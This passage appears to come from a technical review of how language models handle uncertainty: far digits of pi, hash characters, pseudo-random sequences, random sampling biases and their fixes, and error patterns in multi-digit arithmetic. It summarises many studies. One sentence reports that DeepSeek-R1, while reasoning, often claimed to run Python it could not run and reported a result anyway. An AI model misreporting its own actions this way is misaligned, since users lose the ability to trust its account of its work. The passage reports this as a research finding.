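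Hashes also feature in an argument that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Some web pages list a hash followed by the text that produced it. The person who made the list had the text and ran a program to get the hash, but a model reading from left to right sees the hash first and would have to reverse the function to predict the text. Training a model to predict text can therefore demand more than human ability.

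Critics of the argument accept that conclusion but object that a penalty for failing at a task does not show that a network will learn it, just as an incentive to predict lottery numbers does not enable people to do so. Training directs a network's limited capacity to wherever a small improvement lowers the penalty. SHA-256 offers no such improvements, because a network that carried out the first 20 rounds perfectly would predict the hash no better than one that did nothing. The lowest penalty the network can reach on an unfamiliar hash is ln 16, or 2.773 per character, by giving each of the 16 possible characters a probability of 6.25%. This is a reason to expect flat credences from a base model, if the model recognises the string as a hash.

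The claim that nobody knows a quick rule can become outdated. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that tests of unreleased models had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before anyone found them. The announcement doesn't name the algorithms, but it says the US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies on hash functions that include SHA-256, so a flat target for SHA-256 still looks safe.

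| Question | Target for a direct answer | Target for a traced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20th decimal digit of pi | Near certainty, from memory | Near certainty |
| Trillionth decimal digit of pi | 10% each | 10% each |
| 10,000th hexadecimal digit of pi | 6.25% each | 6.25% each, unless the reply can hold half a million steps |
| First character of the SHA-256 hash of a random text | 6.25% each | 6.25% each, or about 16% for the result of a full but error-prone calculation |
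| The same for the word "password" | Near certainty if memorised | Near certainty if memorised |

### The cost of a favourite digit

Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 30% at every far position and splits the other 70% evenly, so that each remaining digit gets 7.8%. The correct digit is 7 one time in ten, and the penalty is then −ln 0.3, or 1.204. Otherwise it is 2.554. The average penalty is 2.419. If the model gave every digit 10%, the penalty would be ln 10, or 2.303, so favouring 7 adds 0.116 per question. A model that gives one digit 91% and the others 1% each has an average penalty of 4.154.

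Accuracy would not reveal a favourite digit, because a model that always answers 7 is right 10% of the time, and so is one that picks digits at random. Post-training that rewards only correct answers therefore does nothing to remove the preference. Pretraining does penalise it, but only to the extent that the training text includes similar digits.

A model may also have learned to prefer some digits because they are more common in real numbers. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) compared the digits of numbers in text with Benford's law, which predicts that small digits are more common in first place and that the distribution becomes more even in later places. The law predicts that the second digit is 0 in 12.0% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%. A small network that wrote numbers digit by digit gave the digits probabilities close to their frequencies in the text.

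A guess based on Benford's law is therefore good for the first digit of a town's population or a company's revenue, but using it for a distant digit of pi is a mistake. The table compares the log scores of the two guesses. To keep the comparison fair, the questions about pi cover only nonzero digits, and the reasoner knows this.

| Guess | First digits that follow Benford's law | Non-zero far digits of pi |
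|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 1.993 | 2.388 |
| Flat, 11.1% each | 2.197 | 2.197 |

Treating all digits as equally likely when small ones are more common worsens the score by about 0.2, and so does the reverse mistake. A model that always treats all digits as equally likely is therefore no better at judging them than one that always favours small digits.

### A bias towards small digits

In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) investigated whether language models carry a preference for small digits over to arithmetic. They first counted digits in Olmo-mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text for the open OLMo models, and found a strong skew towards small digits that resembled Benford's law.

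They then built a test of seven tasks: addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding the nearest whole-number root, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence. Each task has more than 1,000 questions, chosen so that the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers. If a model produced some digits more often than others, that would therefore reflect a bias in the model.

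All the open models tested produced too many small digits. For Mistral-7B, 1s often made up more than 12% of the digits, and 8s and 9s were scarce. This excess is small. If a model gave 1 a 12% chance of being a far digit of pi and split the rest evenly among the other digits, its loss would rise by only 0.002 per question. But the model can work out or copy most digits in an answer, so the total count dilutes any bias in its guesses.

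Shao and colleagues therefore looked at the first digit where each wrong answer differed from the correct one. The skew was much stronger at that digit and close to Benford's law. They could not do this for LLaMA-3.1-8B or OLMo, which read and write several digits as one token.

The skew at the first wrong digit may be partly justified. Digits that are equally frequent over whole answers can still be unequally frequent at a particular position. If many errors occur at the first digit of an answer, and the correct first digits tend to be small, an uncertain model is more likely to be right if it guesses a small digit there. A tester could check for this by balancing the digits at each position separately, or by leaving out errors at the first digit.

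A simpler task avoids some of this difficulty. Shao and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.1-8B only to repeat the last term of a sequence. It wrongly answered 1.81 for a sequence ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, but correctly answered 1.05 for one ending in 7.43, 8.51, 1.05. Over many sequences, it was clearly more accurate when the answer contained 1s and 2s than when it contained 8s and 9s.

To find where the preference for small digits arises, the researchers used the logit lens, a technique that converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token. When the model's predictions were uncertain, the preference appeared mainly in the last few layers. In one comparison, the digits 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely at an intermediate layer, and the probability of a 1 then rose fastest. In the last few layers, the preference followed the output of the feed-forward blocks, which process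 each token separately, much more closely than the output of the attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

They also scored how strongly each neuron in the feed-forward blocks favours each digit. Summed over the whole network, these scores correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. But there are only ten digits to compare, so many other causes that favour small digits would also produce a high correlation.

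Finally, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was writing a digit. On the root-finding task, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's output fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but its accuracy stayed below 1%. On linear equations, switching off the neurons corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised its accuracy by only 0.68 percentage points, which implies that about 4.4% of its answers went from right to wrong. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 points.

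So the neurons affect how often a model writes a 1. The evidence that they cause wrong answers is weaker, because almost any disturbance would correct some answers and spoil others. Switching off the same number of random neurons would show how many corrections to expect by chance. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that their models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and that they have not shown that the training text caused the bias. Showing that would require training models on different text.

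### Sequences that only look random

Digits can look random to a person and still follow a rule that a network can learn. A linear congruential generator, a simple way for a computer to produce random-looking numbers, multiplies the previous number by a, adds c and takes the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. All sixteen numbers appear equally often, but odd and even numbers alternate, and each number differs by exactly 8 from the one eight places earlier.

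In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict such sequences and tested them on values of a and c not used in training. Each network therefore had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in the sequence. With m fixed at 2,048, a single-layer network was enough. It looked back by the largest power of two that fitted in the sequence so far and copied the part of the number that repeats at that interval, like looking back eight places in the example. Its accuracy therefore jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers, and so on.

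With two layers and a fixed modulus m, the method worked for m up to 2^32. The number of terms the network needed as input grew as about m^(1/4), so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many. When the modulus was also new to the network, it needed at least three layers and succeeded for m up to 2^16. In this case, one part of the network estimated m from the largest number so far in the sequence. When the researchers replaced that part's output with its output for a sequence with m = 1,024, the network mostly predicted numbers below 1,024.

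Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they shift, combine and cut off binary digits before releasing each number. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, is one of them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks on versions with a modulus m of up to 2^22. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks had to see about ½√m numbers, which is 128 for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. From m = 2^20 upwards, training failed within the researchers' training budget unless it included examples with a smaller modulus. When a generator with m = 2^16 released only one binary digit at a time, a network still predicted the 256th digit with 95% accuracy.

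These generators are much smaller than the ones in practical use. A linear generator needs a modulus of about 2^88 to pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, and a permuted one needs about 2^49. NumPy's default generator uses 2^128. If the same scaling continued, a network would have to see about nine quintillion of NumPy's numbers before it could predict the next one. The networks had also trained on hundreds of millions of numbers or more from the same family of generators, which a general language model has not. A flat target is still reasonable for NumPy's output if the model sees only the numbers. If the prompt gives the formula and the generator's current state, the model can calculate the next number exactly by working through the steps.

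### Measuring a model's probabilities for far digits

No published study appears to report the probabilities that a general-purpose language model gives to far digits of pi or to the characters of a hash. The closest experiment, in *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), trained a transformer with 19 million parameters only on statements about the digits of pi. The training text paired requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with randomly chosen true replies, such as that the digit is 6, that it is even or that its name has three letters. Early digits appeared more often than later ones.

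With free-form replies like these, a reply can have a low probability either because the model doesn't know the digit or because there are many ways to phrase the answer. If the model knows that the digit is 7 and there are ten equally common ways to say so, each reply gets 10%. If it has no idea and there is only one way to name each digit, each reply also gets 10%. To tell these cases apart, Johnson and colleagues trained the model on pairs of replies to the same request, so that it predicted one reply with the other in its context. The probability stays at 10% if the model already knows the digit, but rises to 100% if it doesn't, because it can copy the digit from the other reply.

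Their confidence measure is the probability a model assigns to a reply, divided by the probability it assigns to the same reply after being shown it. This ratio is 1 for knowledge and 0.1 for ignorance. They proved that, for a well-calibrated model, the share of false replies is at most 1 minus the average confidence.

They then sampled 120 replies for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false replies was usually slightly below the limit, as the theorem predicts. But the measure was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it exceeded 10,000, usually when the reply was garbled. The experiment shows that a small network can learn to signal which digits it has not memorised if its training is designed for that, but ordinary language models do not train on paired replies.

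To test a general model, a tester could draw 1,000 random positions between a billion and a trillion and ask for the digit at each one, with tools and written steps off. For each question, the tester reads the token probabilities of the ten digits, rescales them to add up to 1, averages −ln p over the ten and subtracts 2.303. The result is the model's expected extra penalty on that question, which the tester can calculate without knowing the digit. If the model writes up to three digits as one token, the tester adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the same digit.

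The penalty should be calculated for each question before averaging, because a model that favours 7 at some positions and 2 at others could have predictions that look flat on average while being far too confident every time. Such a pattern would suggest that the model relies on a surface cue, and the obvious one to check is a digit copied from the position number. For example, the model may lean towards 7 when asked about place 700,000,000,007.

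The test also needs questions of the same form for which equal probabilities are wrong. The trillionth decimal digit of 1/7 is 8, the fourth digit of the repeating block 142857, because a trillion divided by 6 leaves a remainder of 4. A model that gives 10% to each digit here has learned to do so for the trillionth digit of any number. Questions about the first 50 digits of pi would check memory, and questions about the first digits of town populations would check whether the model uses Benford's law sensibly. For hashes, the tester can compare the model's answers for random 20-letter strings with its answers for common passwords.

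The tester should also ask the model, in separate conversations, for the probability that a distant digit is 7, that it is odd and that it is less than 3. The answers should be 10%, 50% and 30%. Many models can probably give these answers, since the reasoning is common in textbooks. A model could therefore pass this part and still put 30% on one digit when it has to name the digit.

If token probabilities are unavailable, the tester can sample one answer for each of the 1,000 positions at a temperature of 1. A flat model would give each digit about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so a digit that appears 150 times is clearly a favourite. To detect favourites that change with the position, the tester has to sample the same position many times; 100 samples are enough to tell a 30% favourite from a flat 10%. Models also have favourites when a user asks for a random number, but that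 prompt leaves the choice to the model and has no correct answer.

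## Testing models on random draws

A tester can ask a model to state the chance of each face of a ten-sided die, to predict a roll that someone else has made, or to roll the die itself by naming a face. The first two requests give evidence about the model's credence, and the third tests whether the model can act at random. A model that names 7 every time may still have the right credence of 10% for each face.

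### Why a correct description does not lead to correct draws

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It answered 42 in 78% of them. For 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model favoured 37.

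The model also failed when the prompt stated the odds. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in every call. It switched to B when the researchers swapped the odds, so it was using them only to pick the more likely option.

Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts on five tasks of this kind. They measured error by the total variation distance, the share of probability assigned to the wrong outcomes, which runs from 0 to 1. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call and had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly, and wording the request in the third person hardly helped. The other two asked for the whole distribution in one reply, and their average error was 0.03.

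When the prompt gives the odds, a model can describe them accurately by copying them. A harder test used 100 opinion questions from US surveys, for which GPT-4o had to supply the odds itself. Its descriptions had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the answers it gave when playing 100 different respondents. Smaller models can fail both at describing a distribution and at drawing from it. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could usually name a distribution's type and parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its draws.

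A model needs different token probabilities to describe a random draw than to make one. A fair ten-sided die has one correct description, so the model can put nearly all its probability on that reply. To roll the die fairly, it must put 10% on each of ten replies, because the only randomness comes from the software that picks the token. Separate calls with the same prompt start from the same probabilities, and the model's input doesn't include its earlier rolls. A single reply of 7 doesn't look wrong either, because 7 is a valid roll.

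A higher temperature can't always fix this. For a 70/30 split, the natural logarithms of the two probabilities must differ by 0.85. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, they differed by more than 14. Temperature divides that difference, so reducing it to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

Reasoning in writing before choosing a number often does not remove a model's bias. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before it chose. In about 60% of cases the model proposed running a Python function, which it could not do, and it often reported a result anyway. It also imagined rolling dice or flipping coins, but the model still draws the result of an imagined roll, so the result can carry the same bias.

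### Predicting someone else's draw

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, studied draws made by someone other than the model. In one of their prompts, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and takes one out. The correct probability of "red" as the next word is 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. This forecast has an expected log penalty of 2.89, compared with 0.693 for even odds.

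The full test had about 200,000 such problems, including stories about trees struck by lightning and numbers drawn from a range. The researchers compared the token probabilities with the odds in the prompt. They also compared each model with simple rules, such as always picking the more numerous colour or the one mentioned first. GPT-4o-mini often picked the first option whatever the numbers were, while Llama-3.1-8B tended to pick the second. On the marble problems, six post-trained models had average errors of 0.40 to 0.50 on the researchers' distance measure, while assigning the probabilities at random would have given an average error of 0.27.

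A later replication, Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), gave newer models 10,000 problems each, with reasoning turned off for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. None was calibrated. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, GPT-5.1 did not, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the one listed first. The wording could change which rule a model followed. GPT-4o-mini chose purple in all 100 problems when purple was listed before white, but chose the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 when white was listed first.

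GPT-5.2 may have a correct belief about the marbles despite its result. As with yes-or-no questions about primes, post-training that rewards correct answers can lead a model to name the likelier option every time, even if that colour has only one more marble. This explanation is weaker for the original study, where the prompts for post-trained models asked them to match the odds. It also doesn't account for a model that picks whichever colour comes first, because that rule ignores the odds.

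### Single replies and separate calls

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, including a biased coin, the bell curve and some less familiar shapes. For each distribution, each model made 1,000 draws in one reply and another 1,000 in separate calls. A set of draws passed if a statistical test did not reject it at the 1% level. In single replies, the median model passed one distribution and the best passed six. In separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed only the biased coin.

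With 1,000 draws, even a small bias can fail the test. A coin that should land on 1 in 70% of flips fails if the observed share is outside roughly 66% to 74%. But the biases here were large. Eight of the models had an error of about 0.3 on this coin in separate calls, which is what a model would get by always answering 1.

Models do better when they make all their draws in a single reply, because they can see earlier draws and balance the totals. The draws are then no longer independent. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for sequences of ten random numbers from 0 to 10. Truly random sequences of this kind contain about three repeats on average, and only one in 650 has none. For all four post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, the most common result was a sequence with no repeats, while the base model's sequences had about as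 many repeats as random ones.

The order of the options also affects which one a model picks. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to choose at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When the list began "up, down, left, right", they favoured "left" and "right". "Up" was third in the original list and "left" was third in the reordered one, so the preference was partly for a position in the list.

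Such biases can be harmful when a task requires unpredictability. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers at random, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who knows the probabilities succeeds 75% of the time if each server is equally likely to be inspected. The success rate against the models' actual choices was between 96.6% and 99.9%.

### Human habits and post-training

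One likely cause is that people have favourite numbers and write about them. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* cites pooled surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. West and Potts found that 7 was also the most common choice of the base Llama models, which fits a preference learned from text, though the margin was much smaller than after post-training. The language of the prompt can also matter. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 picked whole numbers from −10 to 10 almost uniformly when prompted in English but not in Chinese. A model might imitate different human habits in different languages, but post-training data also differ between languages.

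There is stronger evidence that post-training concentrates the answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* calculated the probability of every whole number in a range directly from the token probabilities, so its results contain no sampling error. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distribution became less uniform after post-training in all 15 pairs of models. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the total variation distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the post-trained model answered 17 almost every time.

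A model's favourite number is harder to explain by human habits. For example, one Qwen model's favourite changed from 17 to 15 after post-training. When choosing between 1 and 100, base models picked multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, but post-trained models almost never picked them. The psychological account that the paper tests does not predict this avoidance of round numbers.

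Jang and colleagues checked whether any further training would have the same effect. In the OLMo-2 family, the average error on stated distributions was 0.236 for the base model and rose at each stage of post-training, to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. For Qwen, the error was 0.203 for the base model, 0.168 for a model given much more pretraining, mainly on code, and 0.540 for the post-trained version. Post-training therefore seems to be responsible, plausibly because it usually scores replies one at a time. Rewarding one valid number does not train the model to spread its probability over the others.

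### Repairs

The simplest fix is to supply the randomness in the prompt. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to use it. To choose among seven colours, one model multiplied 0.6394 by 7, rounded 4.48 down to 4 and took the colour at index 4, counting from 0. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the statistical test for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the one for the bell curve. The models can also follow the steps of a random number generator if the prompt gives its code and a starting value, or seed, but the bias returns if they choose the seed themselves.

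Even with a code tool, a model can fail to produce varied draws. Gemini models wrote code that drew a random number without setting a seed, and the software that ran the code appeared to start from the same state each time. The draws varied only when the prompt also told the model to set a new seed for each run, for example from the current time. Weaker models did not always follow this instruction.

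Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, tried to get randomness from the model's own text. An earlier method had a model write one random string and derive the draw from it, but Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". The dual-seed method uses two strings:

1. The model writes two random strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one.
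2. It compares the strings position by position, using each character's standard numerical code. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number and divides by 2^16, which gives a number from 0 up to 1.
4. It converts that number into a draw from the required distribution.

With strings of four characters instead of 16, "K7mP" and "x2Qa" give 0110, which is binary for 6. Dividing 6 by 16 gives 0.375, which corresponds to a 3 on a ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9.

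Comparing the two strings cancels a bias they share. A model that overuses K does so in both strings, and if the two characters at a position are independent, either is equally likely to have the higher code. Ties count as 0, so zeros are slightly too common. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 different characters in its random strings, which would limit the share of ones to 48.3%.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five distributions. They measured the largest gap, at any value, between the share of draws below that value and the expected share. For uniform numbers between 0 and 1, Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.717 when asked directly, about the same as if it had given almost the same number every time. The gap fell to 0.241 with one string and 0.141 with two. The dual-seed method had the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution, but its average gap was within the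 range expected from 200 fair draws in only 12. Much of the remaining error came from the strings, because the model can see the first when it writes the second. The method also requires correct arithmetic and a long reply for every draw.

Rejection sampling takes its initial randomness from outside the model. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a flip of a fair coin and decides whether to keep it. To simulate a coin that lands on 1 in 70% of flips, it should keep every 1 and keep each 0 with probability 3/7. This method cut Llama-3.1-70B's average error across 101 coins and four prompt wordings from 0.20 to 0.06. A perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.03 with 100 flips per coin. The method reduces the model's bias but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to decide at random which 0s to keep.

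Arabi and colleagues trained the model itself. They sampled 64 replies to a prompt and rewarded each reply by twice the difference between its target probability and the share of the other 63 replies that gave the same answer. Suppose a coin should land on heads 0.5% of the time, but 41 of the 64 replies are heads. Each heads reply then scores −1.26 and each tails reply +1.29. For such a coin, training lowered the small Qwen model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the target. Training also reduced errors on types of distribution that the model had not trained on, with little loss of general ability.

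### Separating a biased draw from a biased belief

A single experiment can make all three requests. The tester describes a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9 and, in separate conversations with tools and written steps off, asks the model to:

- state the probability of a 7 and of a 4;
- accept or refuse a ticket that pays $1 if a roll already made by a program was a 7, at prices from 2 to 50 cents, and do the same for a 4;
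- roll the die itself, 200 times.

Using two faces helps because a model that is bad at betting will probably misprice both tickets. If it pays more for a ticket on 7 than for one on 4, it is acting as if a 7 were more likely. In 200 fair rolls, a 7 should come up about 20 times, with a standard deviation of 4.2.

| Stated chance of a 7 | Highest price paid | Model's own rolls | Likely explanation |
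|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Same for 7 and 4 | Mostly 7 | Biased draw |
| 10% | Higher for 7 | Mostly 7 | Biased belief that the stated figure hides, perhaps with a biased draw |
| 30% | Higher for 7 | About 10% are 7 | Biased belief |

The tester should repeat the experiment with a die that lands on 7 in 30% of rolls. A model that still states 10%, or still pays the same for both tickets, is not using the odds in the prompt.

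The same design can help interpret answers about pi. A model asked for the trillionth digit has to produce a single digit, just as it does when rolling a die, so a 30% token probability for 7 could come from a belief about pi or from a habit of choosing 7. Habit is the likelier explanation if the model favours 7 equally when it rolls a die, but pays the same for tickets on a 7 and a 4 at that position in pi.

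## Reading the errors in multi-digit arithmetic

A reasoner can know some digits of a large product without doing the full multiplication, whereas it knows nothing about a distant digit of pi that it cannot calculate. For example, 437 × 286 is 124,982. Rounding both numbers down gives 430 × 280 = 120,400, and rounding both up gives 440 × 290 = 127,600, so the product has six digits and begins with 12. It ends in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. Only the three middle digits remain unknown.

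The digit-sum rule cuts these 1,000 possibilities to 111. A number has the same residue modulo 9 as the sum of its digits. The digits of 437 add up to 14, which has a residue of 5, and those of 286 add up to 16, which has a residue of 7. The product must therefore have a residue of 8, the same as 5 × 7 = 35. The known digits 1, 2 and 2 add up to 5, so the missing three must add up to 3, 12 or 21.

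A reasoner with no time to calculate further should assign a probability of about 0.9% to each of those 111 possibilities. Its log penalty for the middle digits is then 4.71, compared with 6.91 if it treats all 1,000 possibilities as equally likely. Applying the rounding limits again reduces the 111 possibilities to 80, and using the fact that 286 is a multiple of 11 reduces them to seven.

The digit-sum rule gives almost no information about any single middle digit, since each digit from 0 to 9 still has a probability of about 10% in each of the three places. The rule helps only with the last of the three, once the earlier digits are known. After 1249, for example, the next digit must be 8.

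A tester can find out which method a model relies on by supplying a wrong beginning for the answer. With the correct beginning, the digit-sum rule and multiplying the last two digits of each number (37 × 86 = 3,182) both give 8 as the tens digit. With the wrong beginning 1248, the digit-sum rule gives 0 or 9, while multiplying the endings still gives 8.

### Accuracy by digit position

The digits of a product differ in how much of the question they depend on.

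| Digit of 124,982 | Input digits that settle it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43 and 28 (4 and 2 alone make it about 76% likely) |
| 2 | 43 and 28 |
| 4 | All six |
| 9 | All six |
| 8 | 37 and 86 |
| 2 | 7 and 6 |

A model that cannot do the whole multiplication should therefore be confident about the first and last digits and unsure about the middle ones, but early tests found confidence only in the first digits. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, measuring confidence by running each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average confidence of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13.

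The researchers suggest that the models find the first digit by rounding, although in principle it can depend on every digit of the question. For 592 × 392, which is 232,064, multiplying 600 by 400 gives the right first digit. The last digit can be found from 2 × 2 alone, but the models produced the final 4 in only about 20% of samples.

When Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the earlier digits of the answer, confidence in the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 for Llama 2-13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 for Mistral. This surprised them because the last digit can be worked out without the others. They speculate that a model can detect that it has already written wrong digits and then writes more. But in the 592 × 392 example, the models' most common output in the sixth place was the marker that ends the answer. Part of their difficulty with the last digit therefore came from misjudging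 the answer's length rather than from multiplying the final digits, 2 × 2.

Models trained specifically on multiplication do usually get the last digit right. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 products of numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits but only about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing.

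Deng and colleagues' explanation is that models first learn rules that use few input digits. For each output digit, they set some of the input digits to zero, multiplied the rest, and counted how often the result still had that digit right. Two input digits are always enough to determine the last output digit and often predict the first one well, but small sets of input digits fail for the middle ones. Across digit positions, these scores form the same U shape as the models' accuracy. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn a collection of shortcuts rather than the method of multiplication.

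The U-shaped curve is weak evidence for that conclusion. A model that followed the ordinary method but made occasional slips would also do best on the last digit, which takes one small multiplication, and worst on the middle digits, which require adding the most partial products. Its first digit would usually be right because errors in lower digits seldom change it.

Carries seem to be a large part of the difficulty. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. It learned the first and last digits of the answer well before the middle ones. The middle digits took longer because each depends on a carry from the right and may produce another to the left. Training a version with three attention heads to write the answer backwards, starting with the units, raised its accuracy from 89.8%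 to 99.3%. Accuracy improved because, in this order, the network has already written the digits that each carry depends on.

Networks also need to store their partial products. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that networks with two to 12 layers, trained in the standard way, got less than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right. A network trained to keep running sums got 99% right. The network was therefore capable of using the method, but standard training had not taught it.

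### Wrong digits with the right parity

A wrong answer can show which parts of a problem a model did work out. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, from single digits up to three digits by four. The problems included every pair of one- and two-digit numbers and random samples of the larger products. Each prompt contained only the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign. The models could write at most ten tokens, so they had no room for written steps, and the software always picked the most probable token.

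Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the problems right. Its wrong answers differed from the true product by an average of 1.1%. For 437 × 286, an error of that size would be about 1,400, so the first two digits would be right and the third would probably be off by one or two.

The model's wrong digits in the tens place showed a different kind of partial knowledge. Of these 3,542 digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). The rate expected by chance is 44.4%, since only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. A general preference for even digits can't explain this, because the correct digits in these cases were even only about half the time.

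Such a preference explains much of the pattern in the units place. Three-quarters of the products were even, and the model's answers also tended to end in even digits. Of the wrong units digits, 89.8% had the right parity, compared with the 79.1% expected from how often the model produced each digit.

A digit's parity is easier to work out than the digit itself. The tens digit of 437 × 286 comes from 3 × 6 + 7 × 8, plus 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42. The total is 78, so the digit is 8. Working out that it is even requires knowing only that 3 × 6, 7 × 8 and the carried 4 are all even. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than exact digits, perhaps because it represents numbers partly as repeating patterns.

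A reasoner that knew only that the digit was even should give 20% to each of the five even digits, which cuts its penalty from 2.303 to 1.609. The study recorded only each model's top answer, so it doesn't show whether Qwen spread its probability this way. To find out, a tester could supply the correct digits up to 1249 and add up the next-token probabilities of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

The effect varied greatly between models:

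| Model | Problems right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Gemma and Llama performed at chance. Llama's tokenizer normally groups up to three digits into one token, but putting spaces between the digits did not produce the effect. Gemma's tokenizer, like Qwen's, already gives each digit its own token, so grouping digits cannot be the whole explanation.

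The two models may have been too inaccurate to show a pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, but when its hundreds digit was wrong, the digit still had the right parity 91% of the time. Gemma got only 2.6% of those products right, however, so the comparison does not rule out inaccuracy as the explanation. Among the Qwen models, higher accuracy did not go with a stronger parity effect, since the smaller Qwen3.5 solved more problems than the larger one and showed a much weaker effect.

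The errors are also not fully independent. The complete set of two-digit problems contains nearly every product twice, for example as 47 × 36 and 36 × 47, and a model may make the same mistake both times. With half as many errors, 92.7% would still be far above chance, but the finding comes mainly from one model.

### Carry errors in addition

Errors in addition follow a simpler pattern. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. Most of its wrong digits were off by one, as would happen if the model added the column correctly but used the wrong carry.

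Wen and colleagues call their explanation noisy quantisation. To write the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the model needs the carry from the columns to the right. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, which together make 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. This total, the carry potential, rounds down to the correct carry of 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds the estimate down.

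Errors should then cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. The researchers estimated that the random error has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With an error of that size, the model would almost never get the carry wrong at a carry potential of 1.51, but at 1.98 it would wrongly carry 2 about 34% of the time. The measured error rates peaked near whole numbers and dropped between them. The fit had an R² of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a flat line.

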